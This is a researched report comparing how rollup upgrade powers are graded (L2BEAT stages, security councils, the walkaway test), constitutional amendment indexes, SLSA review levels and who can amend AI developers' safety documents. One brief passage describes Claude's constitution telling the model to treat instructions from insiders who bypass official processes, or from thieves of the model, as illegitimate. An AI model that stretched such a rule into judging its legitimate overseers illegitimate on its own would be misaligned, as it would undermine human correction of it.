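To keep Stage 1, several rollups have changed who can upgrade or pause them. But L2BEAT has complained that some projects met the requirements by relying on their security councils instead of building the protections it wanted.

### Changes made to keep Stage 1

When L2BEAT raised the minimum council threshold to 75% in December 2023, nine of Arbitrum's 12 council members could upgrade its contracts instantly, and seven could do so after a delay. L2BEAT treated the seven-signature path as an ordinary multisig, which had to give users at least seven days to exit. Arbitrum's users had only two days, because the timelock on the rollup lasted three days and forcing a transaction could take one day.

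L2BEAT explained in its *Constitutional AIP*, a January 2024 proposal to Arbitrum's token holders, that the same 12 council members controlled both the instant upgrade path and the slower one. If seven members backed a malicious upgrade on the slower path, the other five could not reach the nine signatures needed to stop it through the instant path.

Under the new requirements, Arbitrum belonged at Stage 0, but L2BEAT left it at Stage 1 on the promise of a timely fix. Token holders could vote to raise the lower threshold to nine, lengthen the timelock to eight days, do both, or change nothing. In a preliminary vote, 83.8% of votes were for raising only the threshold and 0.1% were for changing nothing. The binding proposal followed in May and passed with 188.6 million votes to about 77,000, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024).

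The proposal's stated purpose was to keep Arbitrum at Stage 1. One voter, the Princeton Blockchain Club, wrote that the change would keep Arbitrum "looking nice on L2Beat", though it considered the security gain more important. Voters chose the option that L2BEAT described as quick and easy, but the change did improve security, since seven or eight corrupt members could no longer start an upgrade.

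Optimism's developers made a larger change in 2025. Until then, the OP Foundation could pause withdrawals, and a blocking minority of the council could keep the pause in place forever. In *Upgrade 16 Proposal*, Kelvin, a technical lead at the development company OP Labs, proposed that a pause expire after three months, or six if the foundation pauses one chain and then the whole group. The developers and L2BEAT chose the three-month limit together. The upgrade also removed the foundation's power to invalidate results.

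OP Labs scheduled the upgrade for 24 July 2025, a week before the stricter Stage 1 principle took effect. It also prepared for transfers between Optimism's chains and allowed larger blocks, so it would probably have happened in some form anyway. But Kelvin gives L2BEAT's requirements as the reason for the changes to the pause and the foundation's role.

By 6 August, all six rollups affected by the new principle (Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain, Scroll, Ink and Kinto) had made the necessary upgrades, according to an L2BEAT statement in Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* (2025). These upgrades reflect fewer than six separate decisions, because Upgrade 16 covered OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain, and Base runs on the same software. Base also designed its council around the grade. Its *Security Council* cites the Stage 1 requirements for the council's size, threshold and blocking group from outside the company.

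Projects have commercial reasons to care about L2BEAT. *Adding layer 2s*, a guide on Ethereum's website, says the site won't consider a network that L2BEAT doesn't list. A good grade is also useful publicity. When Aztec's token holders gave up ownership of its rollup contract in June 2026, Aztec announced that it had reached Stage 2, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership*.

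The projects named the grade as a reason for their changes, made the specific changes it required and, in Optimism's case, scheduled them just before the deadline. This is good evidence that grades influence projects that already have a grade to lose, but weaker evidence that grades improve projects at the bottom of the scale.

### How many projects hold each grade

In its 2025 recategorisation, L2BEAT reviewed 136 projects and kept only 26 as rollups, according to Bankless. Eight were at Stage 1 that August: Arbitrum One, Starknet and the six that had just upgraded. This was still a marked change from November 2024, when L2BEAT's founder Bartek Kiepuszewski said in his talk *Real state of L2s* that only four projects had security councils and three more were about to launch with one. Most others relied on a small internal multisig.

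Since then, L2BEAT has placed Aztec and Facet Bluebird at Stage 2, while Kinto and Scroll have lost Stage 1. On 1 June 2026, a 3-of-4 multisig run by Scroll's own team replaced the rollup's independent 9-of-12 council, and L2BEAT lowered Scroll to Stage 0. At least two of the eight rollups at Stage 1 in August 2025 had therefore lost that grade within a year.

Scroll's decision to dissolve its Security Council shows that a project may give up a grade when maintaining a council no longer seems worthwhile. Scroll's token had fallen in price and its network had become less active, according to Blockport's *Scroll dissolves Security Council, trims DAO roles*. Some members of its community objected. Another rollup project, Boba Network, sympathised, saying that a "security council isn't as easy as people think."

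A broader count from May 2026 uses a different scale. Seidl, in *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?*, sorts 25 chains for the data company growthepie:

| growthepie's level | Chains |
|---|---|
| Maturing (highest) | 5 |
| Developing | 1 |
| Emerging | 9 |
| Early phase | 10 |

Growthepie rated Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, OP Mainnet and Starknet highest. Its levels also depend on a chain's age and size, so they can't substitute for L2BEAT's stages. For example, growthepie had Scroll in its lowest group a few days before Scroll lost Stage 1.

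### What the 86% figure measures

The high share of instant upgrades that Ishmaev and colleagues found seems to suggest that the grades have achieved little. Their 129 projects came from L2BEAT's own data from July 2025, in the categories for optimistic rollups, rollups with validity proofs and "Other". They counted five risks:

| Risk | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular upgrades can take effect instantly | 111 | 86.0% |
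| Withdrawals freeze if the approved proposers stop | 65 | 50.4% |
| Users depend on data stored outside Ethereum | 35 | 27.1% |
| Nothing rejects a false result | 32 | 24.8% |
| Users cannot get around an operator that fails or censors them | 17 | 13.2% |

Most of these projects probably had no stage, because L2BEAT had just moved the projects without a working proof system into "Other", and only 26 projects were still classified as rollups after its review. The 86% figure therefore mostly covers projects outside the grading system.

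Stage 1 exempts council upgrades from the exit window, so it also permits what the figure counts. In April 2026, L2BEAT listed Scroll at Stage 1 with an exit window of "None". Projects have responded to the grades more by changing who can make upgrades than by changing how long users have to react.

Ishmaev and colleagues published no matching figure from before June 2023, when L2BEAT introduced the stages, so their single snapshot also cannot show whether the share was rising or falling.

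Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 incidents between June 2022 and August 2025 from L2BEAT's project pages, official websites and social media. Nineteen were operator outages or slowdowns, six involved bridges or withdrawals, four were exploits or security problems, and three were censorship or failures of forced transactions. Few incidents involved instant upgrades. The researchers argue that this doesn't make such upgrades safe, because the danger remains hidden until somebody misuses the power.

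The incident list is too rough to show whether better grades prevent harm. Six well-known rollups account for 20 of the 32 entries, perhaps because more people notice and report their failures. Two entries record an outage on Base on the same day and may describe one event. Ishmaev and colleagues make no causal claims, and they warn that reporting is incomplete and that the incident types do not correspond to the five risks.

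### Using the council to satisfy Stage 1

When L2BEAT wrote the current Stage 1 principle, it knew that a project could use a small part of its council to make up for missing protections. It allowed this after discussions with the projects. By late 2025 L2BEAT regretted the result, because it had noticed that some projects were more willing to rely on their councils and less interested in strengthening their proof systems or adding forced transactions.

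Its examples were Starknet, Kinto and Scroll, and for each L2BEAT named a protection it would have preferred:

| Rollup | What it relied on a few council members for | What L2BEAT would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Starknet | Processing censored transactions | Forced transactions, and open proving if the operator fails |
| Kinto | Disputing false results | Disputes open to everyone |
| Scroll | Ending an indefinite pause | A pause that expires |

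On paper, at least 75% of each council would have to fail before users were trapped or robbed. That figure counts ten idle members on Starknet as ten separate failures, but they may all be unable to act for the same reason if nobody has prepared them to run the proving software.

Starknet's grade also depends on a generous assumption about how quickly its council acts. Two of the six signers on a multisig belonging to StarkWare, the company that develops Starknet, can schedule an upgrade that takes effect after eight days. L2BEAT assumes that the council members need one day to help a censored user, which leaves seven days to exit, the minimum for Stage 1. But it also reports that the process has "no protocol deadline". If the council took two days, the user would have six days to exit and Starknet would no longer qualify for Stage 1.

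Kinto had fewer alternatives. If it had let anyone open disputes, attackers could have delayed withdrawals by flooding its older proof system with disputes. Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum's software, had built a newer system without this weakness, but discouraged smaller chains from using it because participants have to put up large deposits. Relying on the council was a reasonable choice for a small chain, even if it gave users less protection than the grade suggested.

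These projects all did what the rules rewarded, without hiding their designs or breaking a requirement, and adding a few signatures takes much less work than rebuilding a proof system.

### The walkaway test

L2BEAT proposed closing this gap with a one-sentence rule it called the walkaway test: the existing Stage 1 guarantee "must hold even if the Security Council is permanently inactive." Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet and Ink already met it, and other projects would have had six months to adapt.

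The counterproposal with a Stage 3 also appeared on Starknet's own forum, as *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*. The two plans compare as follows:

| | L2BEAT's proposal | Counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Users are safe if the council does nothing | An honest majority of the council can rescue users |
| Stage 2 | Users are also safe from a malicious council | Users are safe if the council does nothing |
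| Stage 3 | None | Users are also safe from a malicious council |

The counterproposal makes a fair point about the size of the steps. L2BEAT acknowledged that under its own proposal, Stages 1 and 2 would differ only in who can upgrade the code and how. A third step would give credit for progress in between. The counterproposal also argues that forced transactions are too slow for much of finance, where a lender may need to sell a borrower's collateral within seconds. Stage 2 would therefore require several operators to share the job of ordering transactions.

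But it would also let a rollup call itself Stage 2 while its council could still replace the code and take every deposit. Its requirement for several operators could also create a loophole. Starknet already uses five computers to order transactions, and three must agree on each block, but StarkWare controls all five. L2BEAT concludes that this protects users against a broken machine but does not reduce their dependence on StarkWare. To avoid this loophole, the requirement would have to count independent organisations.

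L2BEAT has turned the walkaway test into a warning rather than a condition of Stage 1. Its February 2026 conditions for proof systems still refer to a council minority "that is assumed to behave honestly for Stage 1", and the changelog had no entry for the test in April. On 23 October 2026, L2BEAT still graded Starknet Stage 1 but warned beneath the grade that users could not escape malicious operators "if the Security Council disappears".

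Scroll had the same warning in April, and its council disappeared two months later. The walkaway test would not have covered everything that happened, because Scroll's team also took over the council's powers. Even a rollup that passes the test can lose its protection this way, since Stage 1 doesn't guarantee users notice before a council hands its powers to someone else.

The warning is a sensible compromise because it alerts users to the weakness without changing the meaning of Stage 1 again. But it puts less pressure on developers than a downgrade would, because Starknet can still advertise itself as a Stage 1 rollup.

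### Is L2BEAT independent of the projects it grades?

L2BEAT wrote the requirement that put Arbitrum in breach, drafted the proposal to fix the breach, voted for it and then judged whether the result qualified. The proposal came from L2BEAT's address, and L2BEAT's governance team confirmed in the Arbitrum forum discussion of its *Constitutional AIP* that "we are the ones that made the proposal".

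The organisation behind the grade also organised the response, so the vote is weaker evidence that projects respond to grades on their own. Nearly all voters supported the change, but turnout was only about 7% above the required minimum. Without someone to draft the proposal and campaign for it, the vote might have failed.

L2BEAT is also a delegate on Arbitrum, Optimism and Starknet, meaning that token holders assign it their votes. Its governance team voted for Upgrade 16 after asking L2BEAT's researchers to review it. L2BEAT also votes in Arbitrum's council elections, so it helps choose the people whose diversity it later assesses. It explains these votes in a thread on the Arbitrum Foundation's forum, and has argued for changes to the election process in L2BEAT's *[Constitutional] AIP*.

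Judging whether a council is sufficiently decentralised leaves the most room for favouritism. Anyone can check a threshold or a timelock on Ethereum, but L2BEAT calls this judgement "fundamentally subjective" and makes it case by case. On Starknet, a foundation appoints the council's members and can remove them. L2BEAT's own specification says that members' names or pseudonyms should be public, but its profile of the Starknet council notes that the official announcements give only the criteria for choosing them.

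Money could also influence the grades. In his 2024 talk, Kiepuszewski thanked the teams that L2BEAT rates for their support. This doesn't show that any of them paid for a better grade, and L2BEAT has published damaging findings about Optimism, Starknet and others. Still, readers could better judge the grades if L2BEAT listed beside each one any money it had received from the project and any votes it had cast there. growthepie does part of this by disclosing next to its ratings that it has received grants and other support from Optimism.

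L2BEAT could also abstain from votes on changes that affect a grade. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but projects would lose the votes of a delegate that understands the requirements unusually well. L2BEAT could still publish a technical review.

### Grace periods and changing requirements

Projects need time to respond when L2BEAT closes a loophole. Arbitrum's binding proposal came five and a half months after L2BEAT changed the council requirement, even though the fix was simple. Optimism's upgrade needed security audits, 76% support from token holders and a week in which a second group could veto it. A shorter deadline could push developers to rush changes to contracts that hold users' deposits.

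Users bear the risk during this waiting period. From January to July 2025, OP Mainnet kept its Stage 1 grade while L2BEAT publicly explained how the OP Foundation could steal users' deposits. Anyone who saw only the grade would have missed this. L2BEAT could avoid the problem by showing the pending downgrade and its date beside the current grade from the day it announces a new requirement.

Deadlines also matter to developers. L2BEAT gave no start date for its February 2026 conditions, which require projects to publish the programs behind their proofs. Starknet remained at Stage 1 in October, when L2BEAT reported that some of its programs were still unpublished, so outsiders could not rule out a faulty one.

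Frequent revisions make it harder to compare grades over time. Between January 2025 and April 2026, L2BEAT announced or proposed seven changes to the stages or to which projects they cover. The nine forum threads about these changes had only eight replies in total by late October 2026, according to L2BEAT's index. L2BEAT also consults the affected teams directly, so the projects it grades may have much more influence over the requirements than their users do.

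Meeting a new requirement can also introduce new bugs. L2BEAT's ossification score measures the share of past exploits that hit code younger than a project's critical contracts are now. Changing those contracts resets their age. On 23 October, Starknet's critical contracts had last changed about nine days earlier, and its score was 33%, so a third of the recorded exploits had hit code younger than that. An upgrade that improves a rollup's stage may therefore temporarily expose its users to more risk from bugs.

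## How have other grades of rule-changing power performed?

L2BEAT has graded rollups only since 2023, too short a time to show whether a good grade predicts how people later use their upgrade power. Political scientists have tested a comparable measure for three decades, scoring how hard a country's constitution is to amend and comparing that score with how often the country amends it.

### Scoring constitutions

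Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, found that longer constitutions were amended more often and that those with harder amendment procedures were amended less often. Lutz began with every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776. He weighted each step in an amendment procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, by how much it seemed to hold amendments back, then added the weights to measure how difficult each constitution was to amend. An equation combining this difficulty with the constitution's length predicted amendment rates close to the real ones, and data from 32 countries confirmed the pattern.

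Lutz also warned that a long-lasting constitution with few amendments probably changes in some other way, for instance when judges reinterpret it. A low amendment count therefore doesn't prove that the rules have stayed the same.

Later researchers had trouble building on this index. Lorenz (2005) compared four ways of measuring amendment difficulty and got "strikingly different results". Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that only three pairs of existing indexes had a correlation above 0.5. One pair had a negative correlation, so countries that scored as rigid on one index tended to score as flexible on the other.

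Ginsburg and Melton then used data on 790 current and past constitutions to test whether written amendment rules affect how often countries amend their constitutions. Their regression included the size of the required majority, the number of bodies that must approve an amendment and whether the legislature must vote in more than one session. It also included "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They couldn't measure those attitudes directly, so they used the amendment rate under the country's previous constitution as a proxy.

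The previous amendment rate predicted the current one much better than the written rules did. None of the rules had a statistically significant effect, and larger required majorities were associated with more frequent amendments.

Political attitudes seem to affect whether constitutions change. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) gives the example of Britain, where politicians hold back from changing the constitution even though no special procedure stops them. Greece requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment to give the public a say, but Greeks normally vote on other issues, and the main obstacle to amendments is distrust between the parties.

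However, the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution is a doubtful measure of its attitudes toward amendment. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the California Law Review, applies this measure to the United States. The country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so by this measure American amendment culture is completely rigid. But the Articles required every state to approve an amendment, which could by itself explain the rate of zero.

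### Tsebelis's reply

Tsebelis (2021) makes a more general version of this objection in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*. When a regression includes a past value of the outcome, that value tends to absorb the effect of the other variables. Most of the democracies Tsebelis checked kept equally strict amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a stable amendment rate may come from stable rules.

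In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis tested Ginsburg and Melton's method on invented data in which three amendment rules and the previous amendment rate all had known effects. He left one other relevant factor out of the regression, as real studies often do. With 100 cases, the regression found no significant effect for any of the three rules and estimated the effect of the previous rate at 0.975, when the true value was 0.8. This shows that Ginsburg and Melton's method could produce their result even if the rules mattered, though it doesn't prove the result wrong.

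Tsebelis then built a new index for 94 democracies, based on veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement an amendment needs. The index adds up the share of votes required at each step. Greece needs three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, or the reverse:

3/5 + 1/2 = 1.10

Germany needs two-thirds of both chambers of its legislature. If the chambers had the same party make-up, Tsebelis would count them as one. They differ by 0.281 on a measure of the distance between their parties' shares of seats, so the score is:

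2/3 × 1.281 = 0.854

Tsebelis adds 0.01 to a country's score for each minor obstacle to amendment and subtracts 0.01 for each provision that makes amendment easier. Germany requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those present, which brings its score to 0.864. The average across the 94 countries is 0.88.

Countries with higher rigidity scores amended their constitutions less often. The correlation was −0.335. If rigidity had no effect, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance would be about 0.0003. But the correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates.

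Tsebelis argues that much of the remaining variation is to be expected. Rigid constitutions should all have few amendments because strict rules prevent them, but flexible ones could have many or few, depending on what politicians want. The data fit this pattern, which was clearer for the important amendments that country experts had identified in a survey than for all amendments together.

Culture may still explain part of what is left. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, replaced the previous amendment rate with survey measures of national attitudes. More individualistic societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies less comfortable with uncertainty less often. With these measures included, Ginsburg and Melton's measure was no longer significant. But the surveys originally covered only IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s,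 so they are a rough guide to a whole country's views on its constitution today.

### What written rules can predict

If Tsebelis is right, a score built from written rules is more informative when it is high, because changes will then be rare as long as people follow the rules. A low score means that somebody could change the rules easily, but it doesn't predict whether they will. Similarly, a company's power to upgrade a rollup alone doesn't predict whether it will do so.

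The studies disagree partly because people don't always follow the rules. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where a ruler may ignore the amendment procedure, while Tsebelis excluded them for that reason. This is less of a problem for rollups, because a contract rejects an upgrade with too few signatures whatever the local political culture. A formal score should therefore predict more for a rollup than for a constitution, at least about what people cannot do.

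A contract can count signatures without checking whether the signers are independent, and constitutions have the same problem. Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, argues that the real number of veto players depends on the party system as well as the amendment rule. If one party controls both chambers and the presidency, all three required approvals may depend on that party's decision.

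The design of the score can also matter more than the rules it is based on. Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, scored 37 countries using eight yes-or-no questions about procedure, such as whether an amendment needs a referendum. They used a statistical technique to weight each question based on how the answers varied. Denmark's constitution came out as the easiest to amend and Germany's as one of the hardest.

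Tsebelis's index reverses the order, placing Denmark above Germany. Denmark needs three separate approvals by simple majority, which add up to about 1.5, near the top of the scale. Germany is slightly below average. The rankings differ partly because Garoupa and Botelho's technique gave almost no weight to a required election, since few countries in their sample have one. Methods that derive weights from variation tend to underweight unusual safeguards, even if they are very effective.

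Anyone who builds a similar score for upgrade power should therefore publish the underlying facts along with the total. Readers could then see whether a ranking depends on the rules or on the choice of weights.

### Two reviewers for every change to software

Software companies have a closer equivalent to upgrade power, since anyone who can alter a program's source code can change what the program does for all its users. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting the steps by which software is produced, has levels for how an organisation controls such changes. SLSA's *Source* sets out four:

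| Level | What the organisation must do | What evidence outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, which gives each revision a permanent identifier | A certificate stating the revision's level |
| 2 | Preserve the full history of changes | Records made at the time of each change, showing who made it, when and under which controls |
| 3 | Enforce its own published controls, such as mandatory tests, without interruption | The same records, showing that the controls were in force continuously |
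| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | The same records, showing that the review rule was in force |

The platform that hosts the code issues the certificates. At Level 1 it may rely on its general knowledge of how the system works, but at higher levels it must use the records. The standard is still incomplete in places. For example, its list of certificate labels stops at Level 3, although the levels go up to 4.

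Each certificate applies to one revision of the code, not to the whole project. If an organisation switches off a control and lets a change through, it has to start proving again that the control is continuous. Raising the level also doesn't affect older revisions. A user can therefore check the level of the exact version they are about to install. L2BEAT's stage describes a rollup as it is now, so a user who wants to know how it was governed last year has to look elsewhere.

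#### What the second person prevents

Level 4 requires two people to approve each change, so one employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's account, can't alter the code alone. The two can be the change's author and one reviewer. They must approve the final version, so nobody can get harmless code approved and then add something to it. An approval for one project or branch doesn't carry over to another.

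Two people working together can still make any change. Both can work for the same organisation, which decides whom to trust, so a company can reach Level 4 while keeping full control of its code. This is reasonable for a standard meant to protect a company from its insiders, but users who want protection from the company need a different safeguard.

The protection also weakens as the company adds trusted people, because any two of them are enough to make a change. Suppose each trusted person has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt or having their account stolen. With five trusted people, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.1%. With 50, it is 8.9%. A security council with a percentage threshold requires more approvals as it adds members, but SLSA always requires two.

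A second reviewer may also miss the problem, so an attacker with one stolen account might still get a harmful change approved by a busy colleague. SLSA says reviews "should" cover at least the security of the code, but no certificate can show how carefully somebody read it.

Some changes don't go through two people. An organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates the outside components a project uses. SLSA requires that nobody can alter the robot alone, but a malicious component could still arrive through it. Administrators can change the security settings and the project's history. SLSA recommends, but doesn't require, that removing content from the history take an administrator and one other trusted person.

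If an administrator switches off the review rule, the certificates should show the interruption. This helps users who check the certificate before installing a new version, but not those whose software updates automatically, because SLSA has no equivalent of an exit window.

#### From one ladder to several

An early version of the SLSA standard had a single scale for both the source code and the build, the process that turns the code into a finished program. Under SLSA's *Requirements*, a project needed an isolated build from Level 3 and review by two people at Level 4. A project that reviewed every change but had no isolated build could not get above Level 2.

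Version 1.0 of SLSA introduced separate tracks so that projects could get credit for progress in one area "without blocking on an unrelated aspect" of security. It included only a build track, and the source track came later. Separate tracks show more clearly what a project has done, but users have to check both. An attacker needs only one way in, so a high level on one track gives little assurance if the other is at zero.

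### When the lack of an exit window matters

DeFiScan, which grades financial applications on blockchains, had the opposite problem. When it launched in October 2024, it scored the exit window without considering what an application's owners could change, although the two belong together. An application that gave users too little notice of changes got a "High" risk score even if its owners could alter only a minor setting.

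In *Updates to the methodology* (December 2024), DeFiScan concluded that its earlier scoring method could make the overall risk look out of proportion to the harm the owners could do. It now bases the exit window score on the upgradeability score, which reflects the possible impact of a change. A suitable delay can reduce the risk from a dangerous permission, and the lack of a delay counts for less when the permission is less dangerous.

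When DeFiScan revised its method, the exit window scores of two exchanges, Aerodrome and Velodrome, improved from "High" to "Medium", and Velodrome moved from Stage 0 to Stage 1. The exchanges did not have to change to get these new grades, so anyone comparing grades over time would need to know about the revision.

The revision makes sense because users need time to leave only if somebody can harm them. However, a mistake in the upgradeability score now affects the exit window score too. If a reviewer mistakes a permission that could drain deposits for a harmless setting, the application will also get too lenient a score for its missing delay.

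DeFiScan now also grades any contract that users effectively need in order to use the service, if the same team develops and markets it. Otherwise a team could earn a good grade for its core contracts while keeping an unrestricted key to the contract everyone uses to reach them. L2BEAT, by contrast, has proposed leaving most token escrows out of the stage.

### Gates, averages and the weakest path

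A grade can combine criteria in several ways. With gates, which L2BEAT uses for its stages, a system must meet every requirement. An average lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another. A weakest-path grade considers every way of changing the rules and gives the system the score of the easiest one.

Alder and Birch are invented lending applications. Each has four ways to replace its code, and each way gives complete control over users' deposits. A score of 0 means one person can act immediately, and 10 means many independent organisations must agree and users have a month to leave.

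| Way to replace the code | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Token holder vote | 10 | 6 |
| Security council | 10 | 6 |
| Foundation | 9 | 6 |
| Maintenance access | 0 | 6 |
| **Average** | **7.25** | **6** |
| **Weakest path** | **0** | **6** |

Alder has the better average, although one developer with the maintenance key could immediately take every deposit. If Alder added a fifth way to replace its code, and that way scored 10, its average would rise to 7.8, even though adding ways to replace the code cannot make an application safer.

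Different weights would not solve this. Giving maintenance access half the total weight would reduce Alder's average to 4.8 and put Birch ahead. But that works only if the person choosing the weights already knows where the unrestricted key is, and it may be somewhere else in the next application.

Adding scores makes sense for steps that an attacker must complete one after another. Greece's two parliamentary votes are both necessary, so each makes an amendment harder. It doesn't make sense for alternatives, because an attacker can choose between them. The difficulty of changing the rules is therefore:

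difficulty = the lowest total among all paths, where each path's total is the sum of its steps

Tsebelis's index departs from this when a constitution offers several procedures. It scores the one listed first and subtracts only 0.01 if there is another. Suppose a constitution first lists a two-thirds vote in parliament followed by a referendum, which scores 1.17, but also lets parliament amend by simple majority alone, which scores 0.5. The index would give the constitution 1.16, even though parliament could make any change by simple majority.

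Tsebelis acknowledges that politicians will pick the easier procedure, but argues that nobody can tell in advance which one that is. In Italy, an amendment needs either two-thirds of both chambers or simple majorities followed by a referendum. Prime Minister Matteo Renzi wanted to reduce the Senate's powers and chose the referendum because two-thirds of the senators would not have agreed. Voters rejected the plan. The two-thirds vote would have been easier for a change that senators liked and the public didn't.

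Rollups present the same difficulty when either a council or a token holder vote can change the code, because the easier path depends on whether the attacker has more influence over the council or the voters. A grader can publish a result for each path, as L2BEAT does with exit windows. Graders don't need to make this judgement for Alder, because using its maintenance key takes fewer people and less time than any other path.

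A weakest-path grade depends on a complete list of paths. For a project at SLSA's Level 4, the list would have to include administrators who can switch off the review rule as well as pairs of reviewers. The grade also requires a judgement about what each path can affect, like the one DeFiScan added, because the easiest path may lead only to a trivial setting. Without that judgement, an application would score 0 whether a key could change the colour of a button or take all deposits.

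Gates avoid the problem with averages only if they cover every way to change the rules. Requiring a council to have 12 members does not restrict a key held outside the council. Gates also don't show how close a system came to passing, and they encourage developers to do the minimum, as some rollups did by relying on their councils to reach Stage 1.

Still, gates and weakest paths work well together. A grader could set a separate minimum for each kind of harm and apply it to every path that could cause that harm. Any path to users' deposits might need nine independent signatures and 30 days' notice, while two signatures might be enough to change a fee within a fixed limit.

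## Who can change the safety rules of AI systems today?

No developer is known to run a frontier AI model (one of the most capable available) under safety rules that several parties agreed on and a machine enforces. The nearest equivalents are documents that developers write for themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how a model should behave. Safety frameworks set out the tests and safeguards a company will use as its models become more dangerous.

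A rollup's contracts run exactly as written, but these documents affect an AI system only through people, who train the model on them or consult them before a release. A company can therefore edit a document without changing the models already in use. Its staff can also change a model's behaviour without editing the document, by altering the training data or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

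### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with the document. The company also uses it to produce training examples, so amending it can affect how later models behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says it is likely to change in important ways, and it gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on overseeing and correcting Claude. When Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, it promised to keep an up-to-date version online, but did not promise to announce changes in advance, log them or get anyone's approval.

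Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the draft of Claude's constitution and expects to do so again, but none of them has a vote. Lawfare questioned whether outside reviewers would ever have meaningful authority to amend the text. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because the document is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. This is a good argument against requiring many approvals, but not against a public change log, which would not slow revisions.

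Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains an unusual safeguard. If a group inside the company bypasses its official processes, or someone steals the model, Claude should stop treating their instructions as legitimate. This works only if Claude recognises what is happening and its training has had the intended effect. People who control the training could also train a new version without the safeguard.

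OpenAI has similar control over the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI has consulted the public, including by surveying more than 1,000 people in 2025, but it decided which of their views to adopt.

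OpenAI published the latest revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision reorganises the document around five values, updates the rules for conflicting instructions, changes some default behaviours and drops much of the guidance on style. Each version has a date, so outsiders can compare them. Mowshowitz (2026) used such a comparison in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

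### How Anthropic amends its safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and it has an explicit amendment procedure:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose a change.
2. The board of directors consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.
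3. The board approves the change.
4. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a change log.

The Trust can advise the board to reject an amendment but cannot block it. It has more power over how Anthropic applies the policy. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Both the Trust and the board must also approve a risk report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases.

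However, the policy grants the Trust these powers, so the board could remove them by amending the policy and would only have to consult the Trust first. The Trust's role in choosing directors may make this unlikely, but the amendment procedure doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic released nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Five of them took effect within 134 days in 2026. The July version, 3.4, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

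#### Withdrawing a commitment

The most important amendment to Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not its competitors did the same. The 2024 version described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe, but it acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

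Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both commitments depend on its judgement of what its competitors are doing.

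Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic itself decided to withdraw the commitment that bound it. According to its public log, the new version took effect on the day it was announced. The log includes marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for this one, which Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite". Anthropic explains its reasons in a separate post, but readers have to compare the two texts themselves to see every change.

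#### Definitions, footnotes and interpretation

Smaller edits can also change what the policy requires. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models. The standard already did not have to protect against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it did not have to protect against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger. Even if that reasoning was sound, the amendment made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first applied it to a model.

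In 2026, Anthropic twice revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue, while the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid acceleration. The same threshold determines when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so changing the definition can also postpone the point at which outsiders must see the full evidence.

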